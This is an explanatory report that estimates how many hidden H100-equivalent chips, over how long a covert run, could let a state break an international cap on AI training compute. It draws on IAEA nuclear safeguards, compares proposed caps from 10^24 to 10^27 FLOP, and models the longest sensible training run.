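# How many hidden AI chips could break a treaty cap on pretraining compute

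## What the estimate is for

Several proposed international agreements would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would have to count the specialized chips that developers use for training and check what those chips are doing. The count is never complete, because records contain mistakes and a state that means to cheat will keep some chips off the list. Inspectors therefore need to know how many uncounted chips, secretly used together, would be enough on their own to train a model above the limit.

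### Measuring a training run

A large AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which turn an input such as the start of a sentence into an output such as the next word. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model predicts a huge body of data piece by piece. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next predictions. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP used to train a model is its training compute. A compute cap is the most training compute that an agreement allows for a single training run.

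As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5.5 × 10^12), or about 10^24 FLOP.

Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use accelerators, or AI chips, which are built for the arithmetic involved. A well-known accelerator, Nvidia's H100, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second (FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic. Newer chips are faster and older ones slower, so it helps to count capacity instead of chips. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of one H100, whatever hardware supplies it.

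No chip keeps up its peak speed for a whole run, because it has to wait for data from other chips and breakdowns sometimes stop the run. Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into training, and 40% is a reasonable first value. At that rate, one H100e working for a year (about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds) performs 9.9 × 10^14 × 3.16 × 10^7 × 0.4 = 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP, an amount of work called one H100-year.

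Training the model in the example takes 10^24 / (1.25 × 10^22) = 80 H100-years. Eighty H100s could train it in a year, 320 in three months, and 960 in one month.

Researchers who study verification acknowledge that pretraining compute is a crude thing to regulate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a pretraining threshold because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for risk and because policymakers already use it. Ideally, they think, an agreement might let a project go ahead only after an international body had approved a structured argument that the system is safe, but the science is too immature for that. They add that negotiators may one day have to consider the later stages of training or the running of finished models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that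 even if inspectors proved beyond doubt that a developer used fewer than X operations, someone would still have to show that X was the right number. Estimating how many hidden chips could break a cap is a narrower task that starts from whatever cap the negotiators have chosen.

### Why inspectors would count chips

Training code, data and finished models are files that a person can copy, carry out of a building or send abroad over a network, so inspectors trying to find forbidden software would have very little to look for. Chips, by contrast, are expensive physical objects that draw a lot of power, and only a few factories in the world can make the advanced ones.

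Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, the buildings that house them. Developers are getting better at distributed training, which splits the work across many sites, so the absence of a single huge building is weak evidence of compliance. Covert sites may also be hard to detect, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Under their scheme, inspectors first draw up an inventory from declarations and visits or by monitoring the chip factories. Cameras in the data center or circuitry on the chip then confirm that each chip stays where it should be. The scheme works only if the supply chain is secured first, because smuggled chips never enter the inventory.

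With an inventory in place, each data center can keep a register of what its chips did, let inspectors check it, and then argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. That argument is incomplete without a number for "too few," and the framework of Baker and colleagues has the same gap. They divide the inspectors' task into checking the declared uses of AI chips and ruling out undeclared ones. The second task means showing that nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could serve for a violation. They define large-scale use as the use of thousands of chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might join in one large run, so even fairly small data centers may need monitoring.

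Unaccounted chips here are chips that exist, or that analysts presume exist, but that no declaration or inspection has located. The number that would be dangerous depends on the cap.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have used a threshold of this kind for about half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from power stations and laboratories into bombs. Its Safeguards Glossary (2022 edition) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235), 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for unavoidable losses in processing and are different from critical masses, the amounts that can sustain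 a chain reaction.

Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, report that the IAEA took the 8 kg and 25 kg figures from a 1967 United Nations document, as the rough amounts for a single device. The model agreement for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty then committed the agency to "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", without defining either phrase. After several years of work, a group of technical advisers proposed values in 1977 for the quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the false alarm rate. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group offered these values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them as such. The 8 kg and 25 kg figures are still in the 2022 Glossary.

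Cochran and Paine, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted the IAEA to cut its thresholds about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium. By their estimate, the same design with 3 kg would still have exploded with the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and the United States tested a device with 1 to 2 kg in 1951. They argued that a threshold should assume a skilled violator and be well below the amount needed for one bomb, since a state can divert a little from each of several places.

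A lower threshold makes shutdowns more frequent, which Cochran and Paine illustrated with a plant that makes plutonium fuel. Each year about 15 kg of plutonium stays stuck in the machinery, and the operators can measure it to within perhaps 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. It would take about five years to approach a threshold of 8 kg but less than a year to pass one of 1 kg, at which point the inspectors would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out. Cochran and Paine said that the IAEA's reasons for keeping its figures included tight budgets and plants that couldn't meet even the existing standard. Whoever sets a tolerance for missing chips will also have to weigh what a capable violator could do against what the records can support.

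To help set how often inspectors visit, the IAEA also estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb if the workshops and all the non-nuclear parts were ready. The frequency of inspections depends on timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a diversion, which correspond roughly to the conversion times. The conversion times below come from the 2022 Glossary, and the goals come from an earlier edition that Cochran quoted. The agency could relax the goals for a state in which it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

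| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in fresh compounds such as oxides | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

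Cochran found the top row puzzling. A conversion time of 7 to 10 days is realistic, because he calculated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the detection goal is a month, so inspectors could meet it and still arrive about three weeks after a state had finished its bomb parts. He also doubted that even prompt detection would leave time for diplomatic pressure to work, and he noted that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied because of limited resources and reluctant member states.

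### How far the comparison goes

In a chip treaty, the length of the covert training run corresponds to the conversion time, and the number of H100-equivalents that could reach the cap within that time corresponds to the significant quantity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) explains that nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Accelerators are a similar bottleneck for large training runs. They are also dual-use, since chips used to serve customers can later train a forbidden model, just as uranium can fuel a power station or a weapon.

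Baker's review of nuclear verification is mostly encouraging, since the strongest systems have had no known major failures. But the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on the facilities that states declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite the inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen them. A chip treaty that monitored only declared data centers would have the same weakness, so unaccounted chips need a separate estimate.

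Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate items and a treaty could require a serial number on each. Where nuclear material comes as separate items, the IAEA expects the records to match the stock exactly, and it investigates any gap. Powders and liquids stick to pipes and can't be measured exactly, so the records of a plant that handles them never quite match its stock. Cochran put the usual discrepancy at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, at 0.5 to 1% of what passes through it. At a large plant, this is enough for a state to remove a significant quantity in about a month without detection. But uranium and plutonium give off radiation that helps inspectors find them, and a chip in a crate does not.

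Unlike a fixed stock of plutonium, a fixed stock of chips can eventually reach a threshold, because chips produce computation for as long as they run. Seven kilograms of plutonium in a vault will still be one kilogram short of the threshold ten years later. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, the size of the run in the example above, 80 hidden H100e would reach it in one year and 40 would reach it in two. Either group could then begin training another model, because training does not use up chips as a bomb uses up its plutonium.

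Unlike the IAEA, a chip inspectorate therefore cannot set its quantities and deadlines separately. Under this cap, inspectors who were sure to catch any covert run within three months could tolerate almost 320 missing H100e, but fewer than 40 if they needed two years.

Chips also improve. Bomb designers have learned to do more with less plutonium, which is central to Cochran and Paine's complaint, but plutonium itself has not changed since 1967. A new accelerator can do the work of several old ones, so a tolerance stated as a number of chips would soon be out of date. Counting in H100-equivalents solves this problem, but it does not account for better training methods, which let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. The negotiators would have to lower the cap to offset those.

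Another difference is that physics determines whether a given piece of plutonium, in a given design, will explode, while nothing in particular happens to a model at 10^24 FLOP. A run at 110% of the cap is a violation and a run at 90% is not, though the two models might be hard to tell apart.

As of early December 2026, no treaty caps training compute. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month, and Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

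The estimate is meant to show how many unaccounted-for H100-equivalents, running for how long, would let a state secretly match or exceed the cap if a treaty set one. The answer depends most on the cap itself and on how long a run could continue before anyone detected it. It also depends on the type of chip, utilization, the computation used for experiments and failed attempts before a run succeeds, and the efficiency lost by spreading chips over many sites.

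## From a treaty cap to chip-years

The number of hidden chips needed to break a cap is proportional to the cap, and the proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI hardware. Four include a strict cap on training compute, while the rest focus on verification methods and do not specify a figure for the cap.

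### The proposed caps

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose the lowest cap, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI expects that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably cause a catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs above 10^23 FLOP that further train an existing model. Developers would have to report runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance and get inspectors' approval. They could keep clusters larger than 16 H100e only in declared, monitored facilities. MIRI published a shorter version of the plan, the *Summary*, in May 2026.

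In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) mention 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, but they do not argue for that figure. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as their strict cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues do defend compute caps in general, because training compute is measurable and regulators can act on it before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests of finished models miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. They suggest that an expert panel could revise the cap whenever a model reached a given score on broad tests with less compute than its predecessors.

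*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, sets the cap at 10^27 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes the same cap in *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He chose a figure above the compute of any model that existed when he wrote. He regards compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk and wants the cap only as a backstop, with legal liability and licensing to deal with systems below it. He concedes that a compute cap would have to be quite low to prevent every AI that could cause severe social disruption.

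| Proposal | Strict cap | Other limits | Reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models; monitoring from 10^22 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100e only in declared facilities | Below the level they expect to be dangerous, with room for better training methods |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None in FLOP; a panel could revise the cap | Other proposals often cite it |
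| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | Licenses from 10^25 FLOP; processing speed of at most 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100e) | Part of a 20-year ban on superintelligence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Reporting from 10^25 FLOP; at most 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100e) for running a model | Above any model of the time |

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is half of the highest proposed cap and 500 times the lowest. Developers seldom publish such figures, so the size of the largest runs of 2026 has to be extrapolated. A 2024 Epoch AI analysis, cited by Scher and colleagues, found that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. If that pace continued, the largest runs of 2026 used 2 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which exceeds even Aguirre's cap. The excess might be smaller for pretraining alone, since developers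 also use compute for later stages of training.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have been low even in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues describe such models as near the state of the art in mid-2025.

### The formula

Suppose that a state has N hidden chips and wants to train a model at the cap before anyone notices. Six other quantities determine whether N is enough:

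- C is the training compute of the final run, in FLOP. Setting C equal to the cap gives the smallest run that matters.
- k is the trial-run factor, which is all the compute that the state spends to obtain the model, including experiments and failed runs, divided by C.
- P is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP/s.
- U is utilization, the share of peak speed that goes into training.
- E is dispersal efficiency, the share of useful training compute that remains when a run is split across distant sites.
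- T is the concealment period, the time the run can operate before inspectors detect it, in seconds.

At peak speed, one chip could perform P × T operations in the time available, but only P × U × T of them go into training. N chips together contribute N × P × U × T, which falls to N × P × U × E × T if they are at distant sites. The state needs C × k operations in all. Setting the two amounts equal and solving for N gives

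N = C × k / (P × U × E × T).

The simplest case has no trial runs and a single site, so k and E are both 1. An H100 at 40% utilization performs 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so dividing the cap by that figure gives the H100-years required.

| Training compute | H100-years | H100e to finish in 3 months | In 1 year | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 8 | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 320 | 80 | 40 |
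| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 3,200 | 800 | 400 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 320,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

None of the proposals in the comparison sets a strict cap of 10^26 FLOP, but the row is useful for interpolation. Under the same assumptions, the largest training runs of 2025 took about 40,000 H100-years.

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, errors in its inputs compound. If experiments double the compute that a state needs and splitting the run wastes half of that compute, every chip count in the table quadruples. If the state uses newer chips that are four times as fast as an H100, the number of physical chips returns to the table's original figure, but the number of H100e stays four times as high.

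The formula also assumes that all the chips run for the whole period. A state that starts with none and smuggles them in at a steady rate gets only half as much work from them, so it needs twice as many by the end. Inspectors who find such a stockpile should therefore add up how long each chip could have been running, because the final count alone would overstate the work done.

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the chips for a one-year run would cost $2.5 million under a cap of 10^24 FLOP and $2.5 billion under a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Almost any government and many companies could afford the smaller sum.

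### Testing the 16-chip limit

MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100e without monitoring, so a cluster of that size should be too slow to break the cap. The table implies that it would need 80 / 16 = 5 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. Together, these assumptions make the cluster 2.5 times as fast. A two-year run would be unprecedented, and inspectors might detect it, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

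The limit gives much less protection against further training of an existing model, which the draft caps at 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would reach that figure in 73 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions, and in six months even on the slower assumptions. An owner could therefore break this part of the treaty with hardware that it lets anyone keep unmonitored.

Several permitted clusters could also work together. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, two could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year if splitting the run lost no efficiency. The draft forbids this by treating chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or share a workload over any network. But inspectors can't tell whether clusters share a workload if they don't know where the clusters are.

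An online commenter on the proposal thought the 16-chip limit was a bit too low. At 50% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take nearly 2,000 years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, far longer than the commenter expected the ban to last. Runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so the commenter thought the treaty should allow smaller ones. With a limit of about 64 H100s, an equivalent run would still take 50 years even if training methods improved tenfold.

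A co-author of the draft replied that the disagreement was mostly about the cap. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 500 times as large as the 10^24 FLOP run that MIRI wants to prevent. The 16 chips would need 2,000 years for the larger run but only four years for the smaller one, or two years with 8-bit arithmetic.

### Why MIRI wants a low cap

MIRI starts from the fact that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Developers can use scaling laws, which are based on small experiments, to predict how accurately a larger model will predict text. But scaling laws don't show which practical abilities come with a given accuracy, and they hold only while training methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

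It also said that the models of 2025 might already be close to dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI had announced a plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Better training methods are a further reason. MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and it believes recent progress has been faster. It expected a treaty to take effect one to two years later, when a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model than in 2025. If the threefold rate continued, such a run would match a 2025 run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in less than six years, since 3^5.7 is about 500. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on training methods as well as the size of runs.

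The reader's objection would be stronger if those restrictions worked. Methods would stay roughly the same, and a new model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be about as capable as models people already use. One purpose of a much lower cap is to guard against secret research or an unexpected discovery. Scher and colleagues point out that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

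This insurance makes the inspectors' work harder. MIRI acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. It also doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters at the 16-chip limit, but it chose to give ease of monitoring little weight. A commenter on MIRI's post argued that enforceability should be a central consideration. If 10^20 FLOP were enough to build a superintelligence, a single H100 at peak speed could do it in little more than a day, and a sensible plan would avoid having to enforce a cap that low.

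Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different ways a treaty could fail. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could lose track of tens of thousands of H100e without missing a violation, but a legal run might be dangerous. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, legal runs are probably safer, but a few dozen missing chips could be enough for an illegal one. MIRI says it is not tied to its figures, and its draft would let the treaty's technical body change them.

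### The model and the data behind a cap

The rule of thumb from the start, C = 6 × parameters × training tokens, connects a cap to the kind of model it would prevent. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

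Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the rule. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure Scher and colleagues quote.

Many combinations of model size and data use the same compute. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a fixed amount of compute gives the best predictions when the model is trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, training compute is 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters), or 120 × parameters². The best model for 10^24 FLOP therefore has about 91 billion parameters (√(10^24 / 120)) and needs 1.8 trillion tokens. With a hundred times as much compute, 10^26 FLOP, both numbers are ten times as large, at about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion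 tokens.

Text in these amounts is easy to get and hide. A token is about four characters of English, so 1.8 trillion tokens take up some 7 terabytes and fit on one large hard drive, and 18 trillion would fit on a small stack of them. FineWeb, a public collection of web text that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens. Under the rule, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs 58 trillion tokens, so a state would have to find more text, reuse the same text, or generate some with other models. Data might constrain a violator at the highest caps, but inspectors could not usefully track it at the lower ones.

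Memory is a more serious constraint on very small clusters. A common way of training keeps about 16 bytes in the chips' memory for every parameter, so a model with 91 billion parameters needs about 1.5 terabytes, more than the 1.28 terabytes on sixteen H100s. Scher and colleagues set a limit on memory as well as speed to make illicit distributed training harder. But a developer can train a smaller model on more text. The model in the first example, with 30 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, also takes 10^24 FLOP but needs only about half a terabyte. Training it would still break the cap, though it would predict text somewhat less well than the best model for that compute.

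### Which operations count

A cap has to specify how to count operations. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations in the developer's chosen format, whichever is higher. Without the second count, a developer could argue that an 8-bit operation is half an operation and legally do twice as many. Their two-year calculation can therefore use the H100's faster 8-bit speed and count every operation in full.

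They define a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including large searches for good training settings if those searches adjust parameters. Using another model to write training data does not count, because this changes no parameters.

Aguirre's definition in *Keep the Future Human* is much broader. It counts all the computation that went into a model, including data preparation and fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. If another AI model produced some of the data, that model's computation counts too, and so does that of any earlier models, back to the point where a person changed the material significantly. A small model trained on a large model's output would therefore have the large model's compute added to its own.

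The broader definition would cover a developer who uses little compute to copy a powerful model's abilities, but it is a poor basis for counting chips. Suppose a state downloads a model that took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train and has it write training data for a new one. Under the broader definition, the new model would pass a cap of 10^27 FLOP after 10^26 FLOP of new work, which is 8,000 H100-years instead of 80,000. An estimate of how many hidden chips would be dangerous should therefore include in C only the operations that those chips have to perform.

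A developer might also split a large run into several smaller ones, each below the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a proposed safeguard against this, in which a secure processor on each chip attaches a receipt to its results. Inspectors could follow the receipts back to the model's random starting values and add up all the operations since then. Such processors do not exist yet, and they would not help with hidden chips that lack them.

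### Models that already exist

A state that wants a model above the lower caps can download one. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can run the models or train them further. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open-weight, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Some open-weight models have also passed 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the rule of thumb.

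A treaty cannot recall these files, and MIRI's draft would let people keep using them. This makes a low cap less of a burden, because the public keeps the models it already has. It also means that a secret run of exactly 10^24 FLOP, using 2025 methods, would probably produce a worse model than a state could get for free. Such a run would be worthwhile mainly for a state that had found better methods or wanted a specialized model that nobody had released.

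Starting from a published model takes less compute than training a new one. Training DeepSeek-R1 from scratch would take about 320 H100-years, and Llama 3.1 405B about 3,000. Anyone who downloads such a model can skip that training and use all of the hidden compute to improve it. Scher and colleagues anticipated this, so they count any training of a pre-treaty model as further training and cap it at 10^23 FLOP, which is only 2.5% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

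It is unclear how much a violator could improve a model with so little compute. MIRI notes that researchers understand the effect of compute much better for pretraining than for later training. Later training can teach a model to reason through problems or use software tools, and the gain may be large compared with the compute it takes. A cap on pretraining alone would not limit this training.

A downloaded model helps less as the cap rises. Training Llama 3.1 405B took less than 4% of the compute in a run of 10^27 FLOP, so a state aiming for that level would still have to do nearly all the computation on its hidden chips. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors have two amounts of computing to watch for, 80 H100-years for training a new model and 8 H100-years for further training of an existing one.

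## How long a covert run could last

Doubling the length of a covert run halves the number of chips it needs, so the assumed length matters as much as the cap. If inspectors plan for a run of two years instead of three months, they can tolerate only an eighth as many missing chips, the same as if the cap were cut to an eighth. This relationship fails only at the extremes, when a cluster is too small to hold the model in memory or a run of a few days would need more chips than training software can use efficiently.

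Negotiators can write the cap into the treaty, but how long a covert run could last depends on how long a violator is willing to train and how soon inspectors would notice.

### How long developers train today

Epoch AI's database of notable models includes the length of many training runs, the most recent from July 2025.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days of training |
|---|---|---|---|
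| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 |

Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 across 38 models, each among the five largest of its time. Much of the increase in the table came before 2023. Grok 3 took 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but five fewer days, because its developer used far more computing power at once. In *gw's Shortform*, an anonymous forum commenter, gw (2026), wrote that outside estimates for the largest runs were three to four months as of November. This evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the lack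 of growth in training time since GPT-4.

A state with a small hidden stock of chips would probably train for longer, as developers with few chips have done. Falcon-180B and EXAONE 4.0 are therefore better guides to a covert run than Grok 3. At 40% utilization, each needed the equivalent of about 600 H100s, while Grok 3 needed more than 110,000. Much longer runs are also possible, since OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a game-playing system, for 296 days.

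Leading companies keep their runs short mainly because they are in a race. In a comment published with *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a member of Epoch AI says developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks to improve security and alignment. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

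Long runs also tie up chips that a company needs for customers and experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total.

Neither reason applies strongly to a state breaking a treaty. Its hidden chips have no customers, and if the treaty is holding elsewhere, no competitor is about to release a better model. A three-month run is normal for a company, but inspectors can't assume that a violator would stop that soon.

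### The longest sensible run

Even without competitors, it also makes sense to keep runs short because chips and training methods improve, so a run that starts later can overtake one that started earlier. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) used this to derive a rule for the maximum sensible length of a run.

Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget, must finish by a date D, and buys all its chips on the day training starts. If the run lasts L years, it starts at D − L. Let the computing speed that one dollar buys grow in proportion to e^(g × t), where t is the time in years and g is the logarithmic growth rate, meaning the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Each dollar then buys an amount of computation proportional to

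L × e^(g × (D − L)).

A longer run increases the first factor but reduces the second, because the developer has to buy older chips. The derivative with respect to L is e^(g × (D − L)) × (1 − g × L), which is zero when L = 1/g. If chips improve by 32% a year, g is ln 1.32 = 0.28, and the best length is about 3.6 years.

Better methods and growing budgets reward waiting in the same way. Each multiplies the result by another exponential, so their rates add up:

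L = 1 / (g_hardware + g_software + g_spending).

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) applied the rule to today's world and to a world under a treaty like MIRI's.

| | Growth per year now | Logarithmic rate | Growth per year under a treaty | Logarithmic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.37× | 0.315 | 1.06× | 0.058 |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3× | 1.099 | 1.5× | 0.405 |
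| Spending on a run | 3.5× | 1.253 | 1.03× | 0.030 |
| Sum | | 2.666 | | 0.493 |
| Longest sensible run | | 0.375 years (4.5 months) | | 2.03 years (740 days) |

The rates must be logarithmic. Adding the plain percentages for the treaty world (6%, 50% and 3%) gives 0.59 and a limit of about 620 days, which is four months too short.

### How much weight the rule can bear

The figure of 4.5 months depends on rates that are uncertain and may be rising. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year, which barely changes the result. The rate of software progress matters more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives as its best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. With the newer chip figure,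 a tenfold rate shortens the limit to three months, a twofold rate gives about five months, and a fiftyfold rate gives about two.

Recent data from OpenAI might point to even faster progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) measures how well 13 of the company's models predict a fixed sample of its own code. Since early 2026, the error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger runs also reduce the error, so this doesn't show that methods are improving seven times as fast. gw thinks the jump is largely a one-off that came when OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, after two years of failing to scale up, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once.

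The limit is longer if a developer can add new chips during a run. The developer then has no reason to wait for a larger budget before starting, since it can spend the money when it arrives. Epoch AI therefore leaves spending out of its own estimate and gets a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Developers don't seem to plan their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a paper from a 2023 mentorship program, tested the rule on 95 past runs. If developers timed their runs to get the most from each dollar, they would buy recent chips, but the average run used a chip two and a half years old that gave about half as much computation per dollar as the best available. Members of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, said that progress was too hard to predict for anyone to plan around it. Even so, the longest run in the data lasted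 six months, which was within every limit the rule had produced except the shortest, 5.4 months. The study concluded that the rule poorly describes how developers decide but that its upper limits are still plausible.

The limit would not be sharp even for a developer that did follow the rule. By the formula above, a run twice as long as the best one still achieves 74% as much by the deadline, and a run half as long achieves 82%. A violation also depends on the number of operations, not on sensible timing, so a state that trained for four years with outdated methods would still have broken the cap, even though it wasted some of its effort.

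### Why a treaty makes longer runs worthwhile

Rahman chose the growth rates for the treaty scenario after corresponding with Scher and colleagues. Their draft treaty is meant to stop progress in chips and methods completely, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic and assumes that spending grows only as fast as the economy. The longest sensible training run is then more than five times as long as it is today, because chips and methods improve so slowly that a violator gains little by waiting to start.

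A treaty that slows AI progress also lengthens the covert run that its inspectors have to plan for, and a longer run needs fewer chips. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a violator would need about 210 H100e to finish a run in 4.5 months but only about 40 to finish it in 740 days.

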